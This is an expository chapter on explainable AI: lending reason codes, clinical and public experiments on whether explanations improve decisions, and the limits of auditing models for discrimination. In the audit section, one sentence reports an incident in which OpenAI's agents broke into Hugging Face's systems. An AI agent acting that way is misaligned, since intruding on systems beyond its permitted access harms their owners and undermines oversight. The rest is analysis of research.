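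The official commentary on Regulation B adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must give the actual reasons, even if their connection with creditworthiness isn't obvious. But it needn't describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" is an acceptable reason.

The commentary also describes two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to choose the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among all applicants, or with the average among those who only just passed. In the earlier formula, 10 + 2a − 3b, a is years in the job, b is the number of debts, and the pass mark is 12. An applicant with two years and three debts scores 5. Suppose the average applicant has three years and two debts, and those who only just pass average 5.5 years and three debts.

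| Factor | Applicant's points | Shortfall against all applicants | Shortfall against those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in the job | 4 | 2 | **7** |
| Debts | −9 | **3** | 0 |

When she is compared with all applicants, her main problem is debt. Her shortfalls in this comparison are the same as her SHAP values, apart from the sign. When she is compared with people who barely passed, her debt isn't a problem, and the only reason for the refusal is her short time in the job. Regulation B accepts either method and doesn't require the notice to state what would have got her the loan.

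## Do explanations help people judge predictions?

Lenders may have to explain why they refused a loan, even if the explanation helps no one. To test whether explanations help people judge predictions, researchers show one group a model's predictions alone and another group the same predictions with explanations, then compare how well the groups do. Explanations can appear to help or not, depending on what the researchers measure.

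### Four outcomes

Suppose a bank shows its loan officers SHAP values alongside a model's predictions of loan default. An officer may feel she understands the model better, say she trusts it more, follow it more often, or decide more cases correctly, and any of these can happen without the others.

| Outcome | Usual measurement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding | People rate how well they understand the model | Whether they really do |
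| Stated trust | People rate how much they trust the model | Whether they act on it, and whether the model deserves it |
| Reliance | How often people follow the model, or how far they move towards its estimate | Whether they follow it when it is wrong |
| Correct decisions | People's answers compared with the truth | Whether a gain came from the explanation or from the prediction |

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood a model's outputs.

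More reliance is good only if the predictions are right. The bank wants appropriate reliance, which means accepting right predictions and rejecting wrong ones. When the prediction is a number, Nicolson and colleagues compare the model's error with the person's own. Suppose a sonographer estimates from a scan that a pregnancy is 200 days along, the model predicts 220, and she settles on 215, three quarters of the way to the model's estimate. If the true figure is 218, she was right to rely on the model. If it is 205, her first estimate was closer and she over-relied. Under-reliance means ignoring the model when its estimate was closer.

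Even a rise in correct decisions can hide worse judgement. For a yes-or-no prediction, let q be the share of predictions that are right, r the share of right predictions that a person accepts, and w the share of wrong ones that she accepts. Then

share of correct decisions = q × r + (1 − q) × (1 − w)

Here is an invented loan officer whom an explanation makes more trusting:

| | Accepts right predictions | Accepts wrong predictions | Correct if 80% of predictions are right | Correct if 50% are right |
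|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 90% | 60% | 80% | 65% |
| With explanation | 100% | 90% | 82% | 55% |

She is now much worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. With the better model her accuracy still goes up slightly, because there are few wrong predictions for her to accept. Researchers who tested only an accurate model could therefore report that the explanation helps, and the bank would discover the problem only when the model got worse. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is an extreme case. Its participants saw only correct advice, so anything that made them follow it more often would have improved their accuracy.

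### Doctors with a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states read short descriptions of patients and chose a diagnosis. Each clinician saw six AI predictions, randomly assigned to come with or without explanations. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a model that the researchers had deliberately made systematically biased.

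Clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with the standard model and its explanations than without any AI. With the biased model, they were 11.3 points less accurate, and explanations did not correct this.

The explanations did show the model's bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A developer looking for a shortcut might have spotted the bias, but the clinicians, who were trying to diagnose a patient, mostly seem to have missed it or not known what to make of it.

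This is strong evidence that explanations can fail to protect people from a bad model, because the study was randomised and took place at many hospitals. It is weaker evidence about practice, because the clinicians were answering a survey rather than treating patients. The gain of 4.4 points is the difference between having an explained prediction and having no AI at all, so it doesn't show how much the explanation contributed.

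### Neurosurgeons and brain scans

*Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024) separated those two contributions. In the study, 35 neurosurgeons, most of them still in training, read brain scans from 25 patients with a glioma, a type of brain tumour. They were asked to decide whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower grade.

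For each scan, the neurosurgeons first gave their own answer. They then saw the model's prediction and could change their answer. Next they saw a heatmap of the regions that had influenced the model, and had another chance to change their answer. The researchers had tested 16 ways of making heatmaps and chosen SmoothGrad because it described the model most faithfully. SmoothGrad averages the sensitivity maps of several slightly noisy copies of an image.

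| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neurosurgeons alone | 82.5% |
| With the prediction | 87.7% |
| With the prediction and the heatmap | 88.5% |
| Model alone | 88.0% |

The first increase was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the second was not (p = 0.35). The model got 22 of the 25 scans right, so a neurosurgeon who copied it would have scored 88%. The participants came close to doing this. They changed their answers only when they disagreed with the model, and their pattern of decisions came to resemble the model's.

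An explanation that exposed all three of the model's errors could have raised accuracy to 100%. Jin and colleagues think the heatmaps didn't do this because they gave no reasons and described no clinical features. A bright patch over a tumour shows which area the model used, but the neurosurgeon was already looking there and wanted to know why the model classified the tumour as high-grade.

The study could easily have missed a small benefit. Only 29 participants finished, each had just three errors to catch, and the heatmap always came last, after the neurosurgeons had reconsidered once.

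### The same explanation, opposite effects

Nicolson and colleagues used a similar three-stage design with ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, who estimated foetal age from 65 ultrasound images. Their model estimated age by comparing parts of each image with parts of its training images. It could therefore explain an estimate by showing the training images that the new scan resembled, with heatmaps of the matching parts.

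The clinicians were off by 23.5 days on average when working alone, 15.7 days with the model's estimate and 14.3 days with the explanation as well. Again, only the improvement from adding the estimate was statistically significant. Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, which could also be due to chance. Confidence rose slightly, but trust did not.

Individual results varied widely around the averages. One participant agreed with the model on 49% of the images when shown only its estimates, and on 98% when shown the explanations. Another participant's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Some clinicians were less accurate with explanations than without them. Those who said afterwards that the explanations had helped were generally the ones who had improved, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age, experience and opinions about AI, predicted who would improve.

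With ten people, these patterns are only suggestive, and estimating age by eye isn't part of a sonographer's normal work. The model alone was off by 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better to copy it. In the stage with explanations, participants relied on the model too little about twice as often as they relied on it too much. The clinicians in Jabbour's study relied on the model too much, so an explanation that simply makes people more compliant would help the sonographers but harm those clinicians.

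*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on whether doctors turn to explanations when advice looks dangerous. Nineteen intensive-care doctors wore eye-tracking glasses while treating a mannequin. A screen recommended drug doses, some of them unsafe, and displayed four kinds of explanation. The doctors looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations against 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the increase went to the recommendation itself. Each explanation averaged 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference too small for a study of this size to confirm. The doctors' ratings of an explanation's usefulness had no clear relation to how much they had looked at it.

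### How strong is the clinical evidence?

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical-imaging models. The median study had ten clinicians. The reviewers rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias and only eight as having a low risk. This table counts the studies that measured each outcome explicitly:

| Outcome | Studies | Positive effect | Mixed, no or negative effect |
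|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 8 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 9 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 11 |
| Safety when the model is wrong | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The figure for diagnostic decisions overstates how much explanations help. Ud Din and colleagues give the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example of a positive effect, but nearly all of that rise came from the prediction rather than the explanation. If other studies in that row also compared explained predictions with no AI, they have the same problem.

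The last row matters most for justifying a model, but it contains only six studies. In one, clinicians followed the model 86% of the time even on cases that the researchers had chosen because the model got them wrong. In another, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed.

Only four studies took place in real or nearly real clinical work, and their results conflict. In one, 45 emergency doctors had a model's predictions and heatmaps for chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic, and did not change their diagnoses. Another reported more accurate grading of narrowed neck arteries at three centres. None of the 51 studies measured whether patients did better. So there is little evidence that explanations improve clinicians' decisions, though there is fairly broad evidence that clinicians like them.

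### Ranges for house prices

Experiments with the general public can be larger, though the participants' decisions have lower stakes. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices with a model's help. One group got no explanation, a second got feature importance scores, a third got ordinary counterfactuals, which each describe one changed house, and a fourth got interval counterfactuals, which give a range for each feature. Günther and colleagues also put ranges on their explanation cards for loan applicants.

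People with interval counterfactuals made significantly better estimates than people with no explanation and, in a later round, chose more often to let the model decide. The other two explanations had no significant effect on either outcome. These results are encouraging for interval counterfactuals, but Röber and colleagues overstate them by calling interval counterfactuals clearly superior to the other explanations, because the differences between the explanation types weren't significant.

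The participants also didn't learn much about the model. Those who had seen explanations were no better at guessing its prediction for a new house than those who hadn't. The extra reliance was probably sensible, since people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves, but the experiment didn't test whether they could tell when to reject the model. The effect on reliance disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

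### Fluent explanations of wrong answers

A language model can write an explanation for any answer, including a wrong one. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how such explanations affect people who can follow them but can't check the answer. They gave high-school graduates difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

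The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the model's answers. Each of the other four also saw either the text the model had produced while working out the answer, a summary of that text, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
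| Full working text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the working | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The one-sided argument made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Arguments on both sides increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, which is what an explanation should do. Presenting only the case for an answer is probably a bad idea when the reader has no other way to check it.

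Palod and colleagues also conclude that the working text persuades people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures don't support this very well, because people who saw the text accepted wrong answers no more often than people who saw no explanation. The paper measures false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was highest with no explanation (47.3%) and lowest with arguments on both sides (40.9%). Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

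People's ratings of helpfulness were unreliable. They rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the working text, even though a different model had written the one-sided argument after the AI had answered.

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven charts explaining models, including SHAP plots, partial dependence plots and heatmaps, once alone and once with a description written by a language model. With the description, people rated their understanding 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale and their trust 0.26 points higher. Using a statistical analysis, the researchers attributed 0.24 points of the gain in trust to people's feeling that they understood the model better.

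That finding is useful for anyone presenting a SHAP plot to people who have never seen one, and participants with the least experience of such charts gained the most. But the experiment relied on people's own reports of their understanding, and didn't test whether they had understood or could reject a bad prediction. It also can't show that feeling informed caused the trust, because the researchers changed only the text and measured both feelings afterwards.

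The text itself may also have raised trust because the researchers had instructed the language model to mention improvements in accuracy where it had the figures. Participants therefore read in one description that heatmaps had raised factory inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. A reader could reasonably trust a system more after learning this, without understanding any better how it works.

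### Valuing an explanation by the decision

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) argue that researchers should judge an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision. They want researchers to state in advance what actions are available, what the decision-maker doesn't know, and how good each action would be in each case. Otherwise, they say, nobody can tell whether a disappointing result came from a bad explanation or from a task that left nothing to improve.

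Their argument starts with an ideal reasoner who has all the information about a case and knows how it relates to the truth. An explanation is useless to this reasoner, because software computes it from the case and the prediction, which the reasoner already has. Similarly, a chart made from a spreadsheet contains only the spreadsheet's data, but people find it useful because they can't take in every row. If explanations help people, it must be for a similar reason.

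The ideal reasoner's score is therefore the highest anyone with the same information could achieve, however good the explanation. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, an unnecessary biopsy scores 0, and no biopsy scores a fixed amount in between, here 0.5. A biopsy is then worthwhile only if the chance of disease is above 50%.

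To complete the example with invented numbers, suppose the records divide patients into two equal groups, one with a 70% chance of disease and one with a 10% chance. Without any information about individuals, the best policy is never to do a biopsy, which scores 0.5. The ideal reasoner does a biopsy on everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, and scores (0.7 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.6. Now compare a doctor who sees only the model's predictions with the same doctor using two different explanations:

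| | Biopsies in the 70% group | Biopsies in the 10% group | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never do a biopsy | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Doctor with the prediction | 80% | 20% | 0.54 |
| Doctor with explanation A | 90% | 10% | 0.57 |
| Doctor with explanation B | 100% | 40% | 0.52 |
| Ideal reasoner | 100% | 0% | 0.60 |

With only the prediction, the doctor scores ½ × (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5) + ½ × (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.54. An explanation can add at most 0.06, and explanation A adds half of that. Explanation B leads the doctor to do a biopsy on every high-risk patient, but also on so many others that the score is lower than with no explanation. If the doctor had already scored 0.59, even a perfect explanation could have added only 0.01, and an experiment would probably have found no effect.

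Guo and colleagues used this approach to reanalyse two earlier studies. In the first, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did badly on their own. Showing them heatmaps over the words raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and showing them similar examples raised it by 8. In the second, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The effect of explanations on their accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 points, because they contained almost nothing that people hadn't already picked up from the text. Trying out the task without explanations first would have revealed this.

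With the fake reviews, heatmaps that highlighted words *at random* also raised accuracy, by 7 points, and the margins of error for real and random heatmaps overlap. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully. Whatever the reason, better decisions don't prove that an explanation is true of the model, as Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighter also showed.

Someone also has to choose the scores. If missing a disease is much worse than an unnecessary biopsy, the score for doing nothing should be lower, and explanation B might rank first. Guo and colleagues suggest comparing explanations under many possible scoring rules when the right one is unclear. Their method needs a true answer to compare decisions with, so it suits biopsy decisions better than explaining a refusal to an applicant. Researchers could still test part of the value of explaining a refusal, such as whether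 it helps applicants decide correctly when to appeal.

### When explanations do help

The factory inspectors in the example text were real people looking for defects on circuit boards, and heatmaps raised their detection rate from 82% to 93% without slowing them down. A heatmap shows an inspector which part of the board to examine, and she can then see for herself whether a component is missing. The neurosurgeons couldn't check predictions this way, because looking harder at the highlighted region didn't reveal the tumour's grade. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* reports a benefit for eye disease from a similar aid, boxes around suspicious patches of the retina. However, only six people read the images, and three of them were among the paper's authors.

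Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only when they let people verify the prediction. Guo and colleagues disagree, arguing that an explanation could also help by showing that a model is unreliable for a certain kind of case, prompting people to use their own knowledge. In both cases, the reader needs information that doesn't come from the model. For example, if the explanation for a loan refusal cites an unpaid debt, an applicant who knows she has repaid it can catch an error that a loan officer reading the same explanation would miss.

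Explanations may also work better when they make people compare alternatives. In Ud Din and colleagues' review, the two studies with positive safety results both did this. One gave 10 clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis. The other showed similar past cases to 16 clinicians, whose accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. The study that gave arguments for and against exam answers fits the same pattern, which is promising, but all three studies were small.

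### Are the designs or the readers to blame?

One possible objection is that most experiments used poor explanations, and some evidence supports it. For prostate scans, two studies with ten radiologists each found that heatmaps and similar methods were of little use, while a third, with seven radiologists, reported that explanations in terms of medical concepts improved accuracy. Many of the other tasks may have left little room for improvement, as judging product reviews did.

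But better heatmaps alone probably won't solve the problem. Ud Din and colleagues mention an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. The researchers had designed the explanations by hand, which ruled out errors from an explanation algorithm, but the explanations still didn't reduce reliance on wrong suggestions. In Jabbour's study, too, the explanations showed the fault. The defence is more convincing for other kinds of explanation, such as similar cases or opposing arguments, but the evidence for those comes from few people. Ud Din and colleagues cite an experiment with 118 participants, who weren't medical experts, as their strongest evidence for counterfactuals.

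The other reply is that people need training. Expertise in the subject isn't enough, since neurosurgeons reading brain scans gained almost nothing from explanations. A short introduction to the charts doesn't seem to be enough either, since clinicians who watched a video about the task still chose between SHAP charts at about the rate of chance. Training would have to teach people what a faulty model looks like. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings make people less likely to adopt an AI's bias when classifying tissue samples from fictional patients. But in Adebayo and colleagues' dog-breed experiment, a warning was enough only when combined with an explanation that could test for a particular shortcut.

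## What can an audit establish with explanations?

An auditor has more time than the clinicians who missed a model's bias while diagnosing patients. She can also look at thousands of predictions and has a standard to compare them with. How much she can establish depends on what the company lets her see and whether it wants her to find problems.

### Who holds the model, the data and the standard?

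A company can review its own model before using it, a regulator can decide whether to let a product onto the market, and an outsider can examine a model that is already making decisions.

| | Who holds the model | Who holds the data | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | The company, whose reviewers can run it freely | The company | The company, often following a regulator's guidance |
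| Regulator's approval | The company | The company, which submits test results | The regulator or the legislature |
| Outside audit | The company, which may do no more than answer queries | The company, plus whatever the auditor collects | The auditor, who often takes it from a law |

Bank model validation is an internal review. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, SR 11-7, asking banks to give this work to people who had not built the model and had no stake in its approval. These validators were to examine the reasoning behind the model, compare its predictions with what later happened, and keep monitoring it. They work for the bank, so they can rerun the model on any case and question its developers.

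A company that wants to sell a medical device in the United States applies to the Food and Drug Administration. For most devices that contain machine learning, the company has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. For the riskiest devices, it has to provide evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. The agency can reject the application, but it bases its decision mainly on documents and test results that the company produced.

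*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) says that outside auditors can be consulting firms, groups of users or state regulators. Their access varies and can be very limited. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

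These differences determine how strong an explanation is as evidence. A bank's validator who doubts a SHAP value can change the feature and run the model again, but an outside auditor who gets the same value from the bank may have no way to test it.

### Direct use and stand-ins

Discrimination is a good test case because all three kinds of examiner may have to look for it and it can happen in two ways.

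A model uses a protected trait directly if the trait is one of its inputs and affects the score. Suppose a lender's model adds points for being a man. An accurate counterfactual could show a refused woman that she would have got the loan as a man, and an interventional SHAP value would attribute part of her score to gender. An auditor who can run the model doesn't need either explanation, because she can change the gender in each application, leave everything else alone, and see which decisions change. She should try many applications, because a complicated model might use gender only for some people.

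A model can also use a stand-in for the trait, meaning a feature correlated with it. Suppose 80% of an ethnic group and 20% of everyone else live in a certain district, and the model takes ten points off for living there. Members of the group lose eight points on average and everyone else loses two, a gap of six points, even though the model never receives anyone's ethnicity.

A refused applicant from this district might learn that she would have got the loan if she had lived elsewhere. Her neighbour, who doesn't belong to the group, could get the same explanation. It would be accurate for both of them, but it wouldn't include the figures of 80% and 20%, which the auditor has to get from another source, such as a census. Conditional SHAP values can reveal the connection between the trait and the features, as they did for age and years in the job, but only with data that link the two. Companies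 often avoid collecting such data.

Deleting the district may not help much, because a large dataset usually contains other features that carry some of the same information. Stand-ins are also hard to define, since nearly every feature has some relation to nearly every trait. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) criticises a definition that depends on the outcome a model predicts, because the same feature could then be a stand-in in one task but not in another. It instead measures how strongly a feature is related to group membership, and proposes adjusting the feature to weaken that relation as an alternative to deleting it.

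Even a strong relation doesn't settle whether the lender may use the feature. European law, for example, allows a rule that disadvantages a protected group if the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. An explanation can show that the district affects the score, but not that the lender needs to use the district to achieve its aim.

A better way to investigate necessity is to look for another model that predicts defaults about as well and has a smaller gap. Such a model may well exist, since training procedures are often underspecified. Finding one may still not settle the question. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* mentions the view that a company need not adopt a less discriminatory model if that model fails to meet the "business objective", however the company defines that.

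The auditor may also need to know where the gap comes from. Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, criticize research on explanations for paying too little attention to whether a bias originates in the system or mirrors inequality in society. The explanation, ten points off for the district, would be the same whether people there default more often because a factory closed or the lender recorded their late payments more strictly. Retraining the model on better records would address only the second cause.

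### Do explanations make discrimination visible?

Claims that explanations promote fairness are hard to assess as a group. *Explanations as Bias Detectors* (2025) cites a survey by Deck and colleagues (2024) for the criticism that the field uses its terms inconsistently, and adds that the field has no standard procedure. For example, "explanations make lending fairer" could mean that they reveal the use of gender, help applicants appeal, or narrow the gap in approvals, and evidence for one of these claims isn't evidence for the others.

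In an experiment reported in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), participants made decisions with the help of a model that was biased either directly, through a protected feature, or indirectly, through a stand-in for one. Explanations made them significantly better at recognising that the directly biased model was unfair, but had no significant effect on how fair they thought the indirectly biased model was. This is what one would expect from the district example, where the explanation lacks the fact that makes the feature suspicious.

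Recognising unfairness did not make the participants' own decisions fairer. With explanations, their decisions became significantly less equal between men and women, and the paper concludes that explanations led people to accept the model's biases. An auditor doesn't make the loan decisions, so the result about recognition matters more to her. But a bank that gives its loan officers explanations to protect against discrimination should worry about the effect on their decisions.

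Auditors can also analyze explanations with software instead of reading them. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) tests this on models that detect hate speech. For each model, the researchers measured how much weight the explanations gave to words about race, gender or religion in a few hundred texts. They then checked whether models with higher weights treated individual cases more unfairly in a separate test set. The weights did not reliably identify the fairest of several models.

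The researchers also tested whether explanations can show which of a model's predictions are biased. Some explanation methods did this significantly better than others, but the usual tests of faithfulness didn't predict which. For race, a method's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores had no clear link to how well it detected biased predictions. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, so an explanation method has to combine many small contributions into one weight per word. It can average them, which lets positive and negative contributions cancel, or it can measure their overall size. Averaging was consistently worse at identifying bias, even though it sometimes scored better for faithfulness.

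An auditor who wants to use explanations to find biased predictions should first try the method on some predictions she knows are biased and some she knows aren't, even if the method got a good faithfulness score in another setting.

### When the company chooses the explanation

All this assumes that the auditor gets an honest explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes situations in which everyone wants the same thing from those in which interests conflict. A company that builds software to detect skin cancer wants the doctors who use it to understand its mistakes. A bank that has refused a loan knows the applicant might use its explanation to prove discrimination, so it has reason to prefer one she can't contest.

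A bank can get a favorable explanation without lying, because established methods can explain the same prediction differently. Bordt and colleagues used four of them to explain a single prediction by a single model, based on 12 facts about a person. One version of SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the first feature, while a method based on counterfactuals attributed the largest share to the ninth. They argue that none of the four is the correct one, because there is no unique answer to how much each feature contributed to the output of a complicated function. They add that experts who inspected the model itself couldn't find a unique answer either.

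The earlier Regulation B example had the same ambiguity, since the lender could accurately cite either the applicant's debts or her short time in the job. If time in the job was a stand-in for age, she would have grounds to suspect this only if the lender cited it. Researchers have also shown that a company can design its explanations to hide what its model relies on.

People have ways to deal with this problem when they explain things to each other. Courts expect witnesses to tell the truth, and a colleague who gives false reasons will eventually lose our trust. Bordt and colleagues point out that this second safeguard depends on a long relationship in which the listener can test what she hears. A loan applicant may deal with the bank only once and can't test its explanation. A regulator who supervises the bank for years is better placed, at least if she can catch a false explanation.

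Bordt and colleagues conclude that when interests conflict, post hoc explanations of single decisions are unsuitable for lawmakers' purposes. They think testing the decisions themselves is usually better. They argue that a society unwilling to leave the company any discretion has to forbid black boxes for that purpose and require interpretable or otherwise constrained models.

The argument about ambiguity is convincing, but it is weaker when the law or the regulator fixes the question. "Would you have approved this application if the debt had not been on record?" has one correct answer for a given model. The applicant with the receipt needs only that answer, but she has to rely on the bank to give it truthfully, so someone has to be able to check the bank's answer.

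### Checking explanations against other people's decisions

Applicants can check the explanations by pooling their letters. Suppose a bank tells one of them, "We approve people who earn more than £40,000 and have no debts." If the bank refused another applicant who fits that description, the explanation is wrong about him. A consumer group could collect thousands of decisions and explanations and look for contradictions without access to the model.

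Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many applicants such a group would need. They treat an explanation of case x as a region R around x together with a simple rule g that is supposed to reproduce the model's decisions inside that region. The explanation's error is the share of people in the region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision:

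L(x) = Pr[ g(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in R ]

The auditor chooses a limit γ, such as 30%, and counts an explanation as failed if its error reaches the limit. She wants to estimate the share of the bank's explanations that fail. To do this, she needs other applicants inside the region each explanation covers, which may be very small. If an explanation covers 1 applicant in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 contains on average 0.1 other people it covers. About nine in ten such explanations would cover nobody else in the sample. She would need about 300,000 applicants to have 30 people to check each explanation against.

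She might hope to make up for this by combining the few checks she has from many explanations. An invented example with two banks shows why that can fail:

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| How often the explanations are wrong | Half are wrong for 40% of the people they cover, half for nobody | All are wrong for 20% of the people they cover |
| Share that fail, with a limit of 30% | 50% | 0% |
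| Chance that one other applicant contradicts an explanation | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that two other applicants both contradict it | 8% | 4% |

If the auditor never has more than one other person per explanation, the two banks look identical to her, even though half of Bank A's explanations fail and none of Bank B's do. She can distinguish the banks only when she has at least two people in the same region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's proof uses a more elaborate version of this idea, in which even several people per region reveal nothing.

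They call the share of people in the smallest region the locality, λ. Their main theorem is that for any method of auditing, there is some model and some set of explanations for which the auditor has at least a one-in-three chance of a wrong estimate if her sample is no larger than

c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where ε is the larger of her two margins of error and c₀ and c₁ are constants. For a small ε, this means that the number of applicants she needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. If the regions are half the size, she needs about twice as many people. They also give a method that succeeds with a number of applicants that again grows in proportion to 1/λ, so small regions really are the main obstacle.

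The region where an explanation is accurate can be very small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider cases that lie on three nested spheres, and a model that gives those on the middle sphere a different decision from the rest. An explanation consists of a ball around one case on the outer sphere and a flat boundary through that ball. They prove that, with d features, the explanation must either be wrong for at least a sixth of the cases it covers or cover no more than 3^(1−d) of all cases. That limit is 1 case in 19,683 with 10 features, and less than one in a billion with 20. They consider this kind of audit practically impossible for images, which have thousands of pixels.

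The theorem concerns the worst case and a demanding question. An auditor who only wants to estimate the average error of the explanations needs less data. With 1,000 applicants and regions that each cover 1 in 10,000 applicants, she would find about 100 instances in which one applicant falls into another's region, and could notice if, say, 20 of them contradicted the explanation. But if each region covered one in a billion, she would almost certainly find no such instances.

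The result also doesn't cover SHAP values, because a SHAP value comes without a region or a rule. That leaves an auditor with no prediction about other people to test. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that anchors, which are rules with explicit conditions, can be auditable for tables with few features. The loan card, with its limits for age, income and balance, should also be auditable if those limits are wide.

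An explanation must pass such a check to be trusted, but it can fit everyone in its region and still mislead in some other way. According to Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, the only way forward is an independent auditor with more access to the model than ordinary users have.

### What the auditor knows already

More access to the model helps only if the company's customers get the same model. Auditors often have to announce themselves, so a company could give them better answers than everyone else. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention two cases where researchers studying Meta's platforms found discrepancies. In one, Meta had supplied inconsistent data. In the other, Facebook's recommendation algorithm behaved differently before and during the study.

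An auditor can compare how often a model gives the favourable answer to each of two groups, but a company can easily change its answers to make these rates equal. One proposal is for the auditor to also have her own evidence of what the right answers are and test the company's answers against it, so that a company that changes its answers to look fair will look inaccurate.

Suppose an auditor sends a lender 100 applications from older people and 100 from younger people. The lender's real model would approve 60 of the older applicants and 40 of the younger ones. To report equal approval rates, the lender has to change at least 20 of the 200 answers. Suppose also that the auditor knows the right answer in every case, and that the real model gets 10 wrong. If the lender changes 20 answers at random, about 19 changes make a right answer wrong and one makes a wrong answer right, so the auditor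 sees about 28 errors. If she treats more than 20 errors as a sign of dishonesty, she catches the lender.

She wouldn't have caught a lender with a smaller gap, because with these invented numbers a gap of up to about 11 points could stay below her limit. A lower limit would catch smaller gaps but could also lead her to accuse an honest lender whose model is merely inaccurate. Her evidence therefore restricts how much unfairness a company can conceal but doesn't rule out concealment.

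Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an auditor's evidence is useless if the company knows what it is, because the company can then always choose answers that look both fair and accurate. The auditor therefore can't rely on a public data set or on a list of expectations she has published in advance. Writing down expectations before looking at a model is still good practice, but an auditor who distrusts the company should keep the list secret until the audit is over.

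They also calculate the chance of catching a company that changes as few answers as possible. This chance depends on δ, the distance between the auditor's evidence and the nearest set of answers that would look fair, and on τ, the amount of error she tolerates. If δ is zero, a company can look fair without looking inaccurate, and she catches none of these companies. If δ is as large as τ, she catches all of them. For values in between, they assume that all the models within her tolerance are equally likely, because she has no better information.

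The method requires the auditor to know the right answers, which are harder to get in lending than in content moderation, the example Garcia Bourrée and colleagues use. An auditor can write a harmless post that any moderation system ought to accept, but nobody knows whether an applicant would have repaid a loan she never received. If the auditor relies on past lending decisions instead, and those decisions were discriminatory, an honest and fair lender could look inaccurate.

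### Proving that the bank followed the procedure

Another part of the problem is that nobody outside the bank can tell whether it computed an explanation using its real model and the promised method. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to let the bank prove that it did, without revealing the model.

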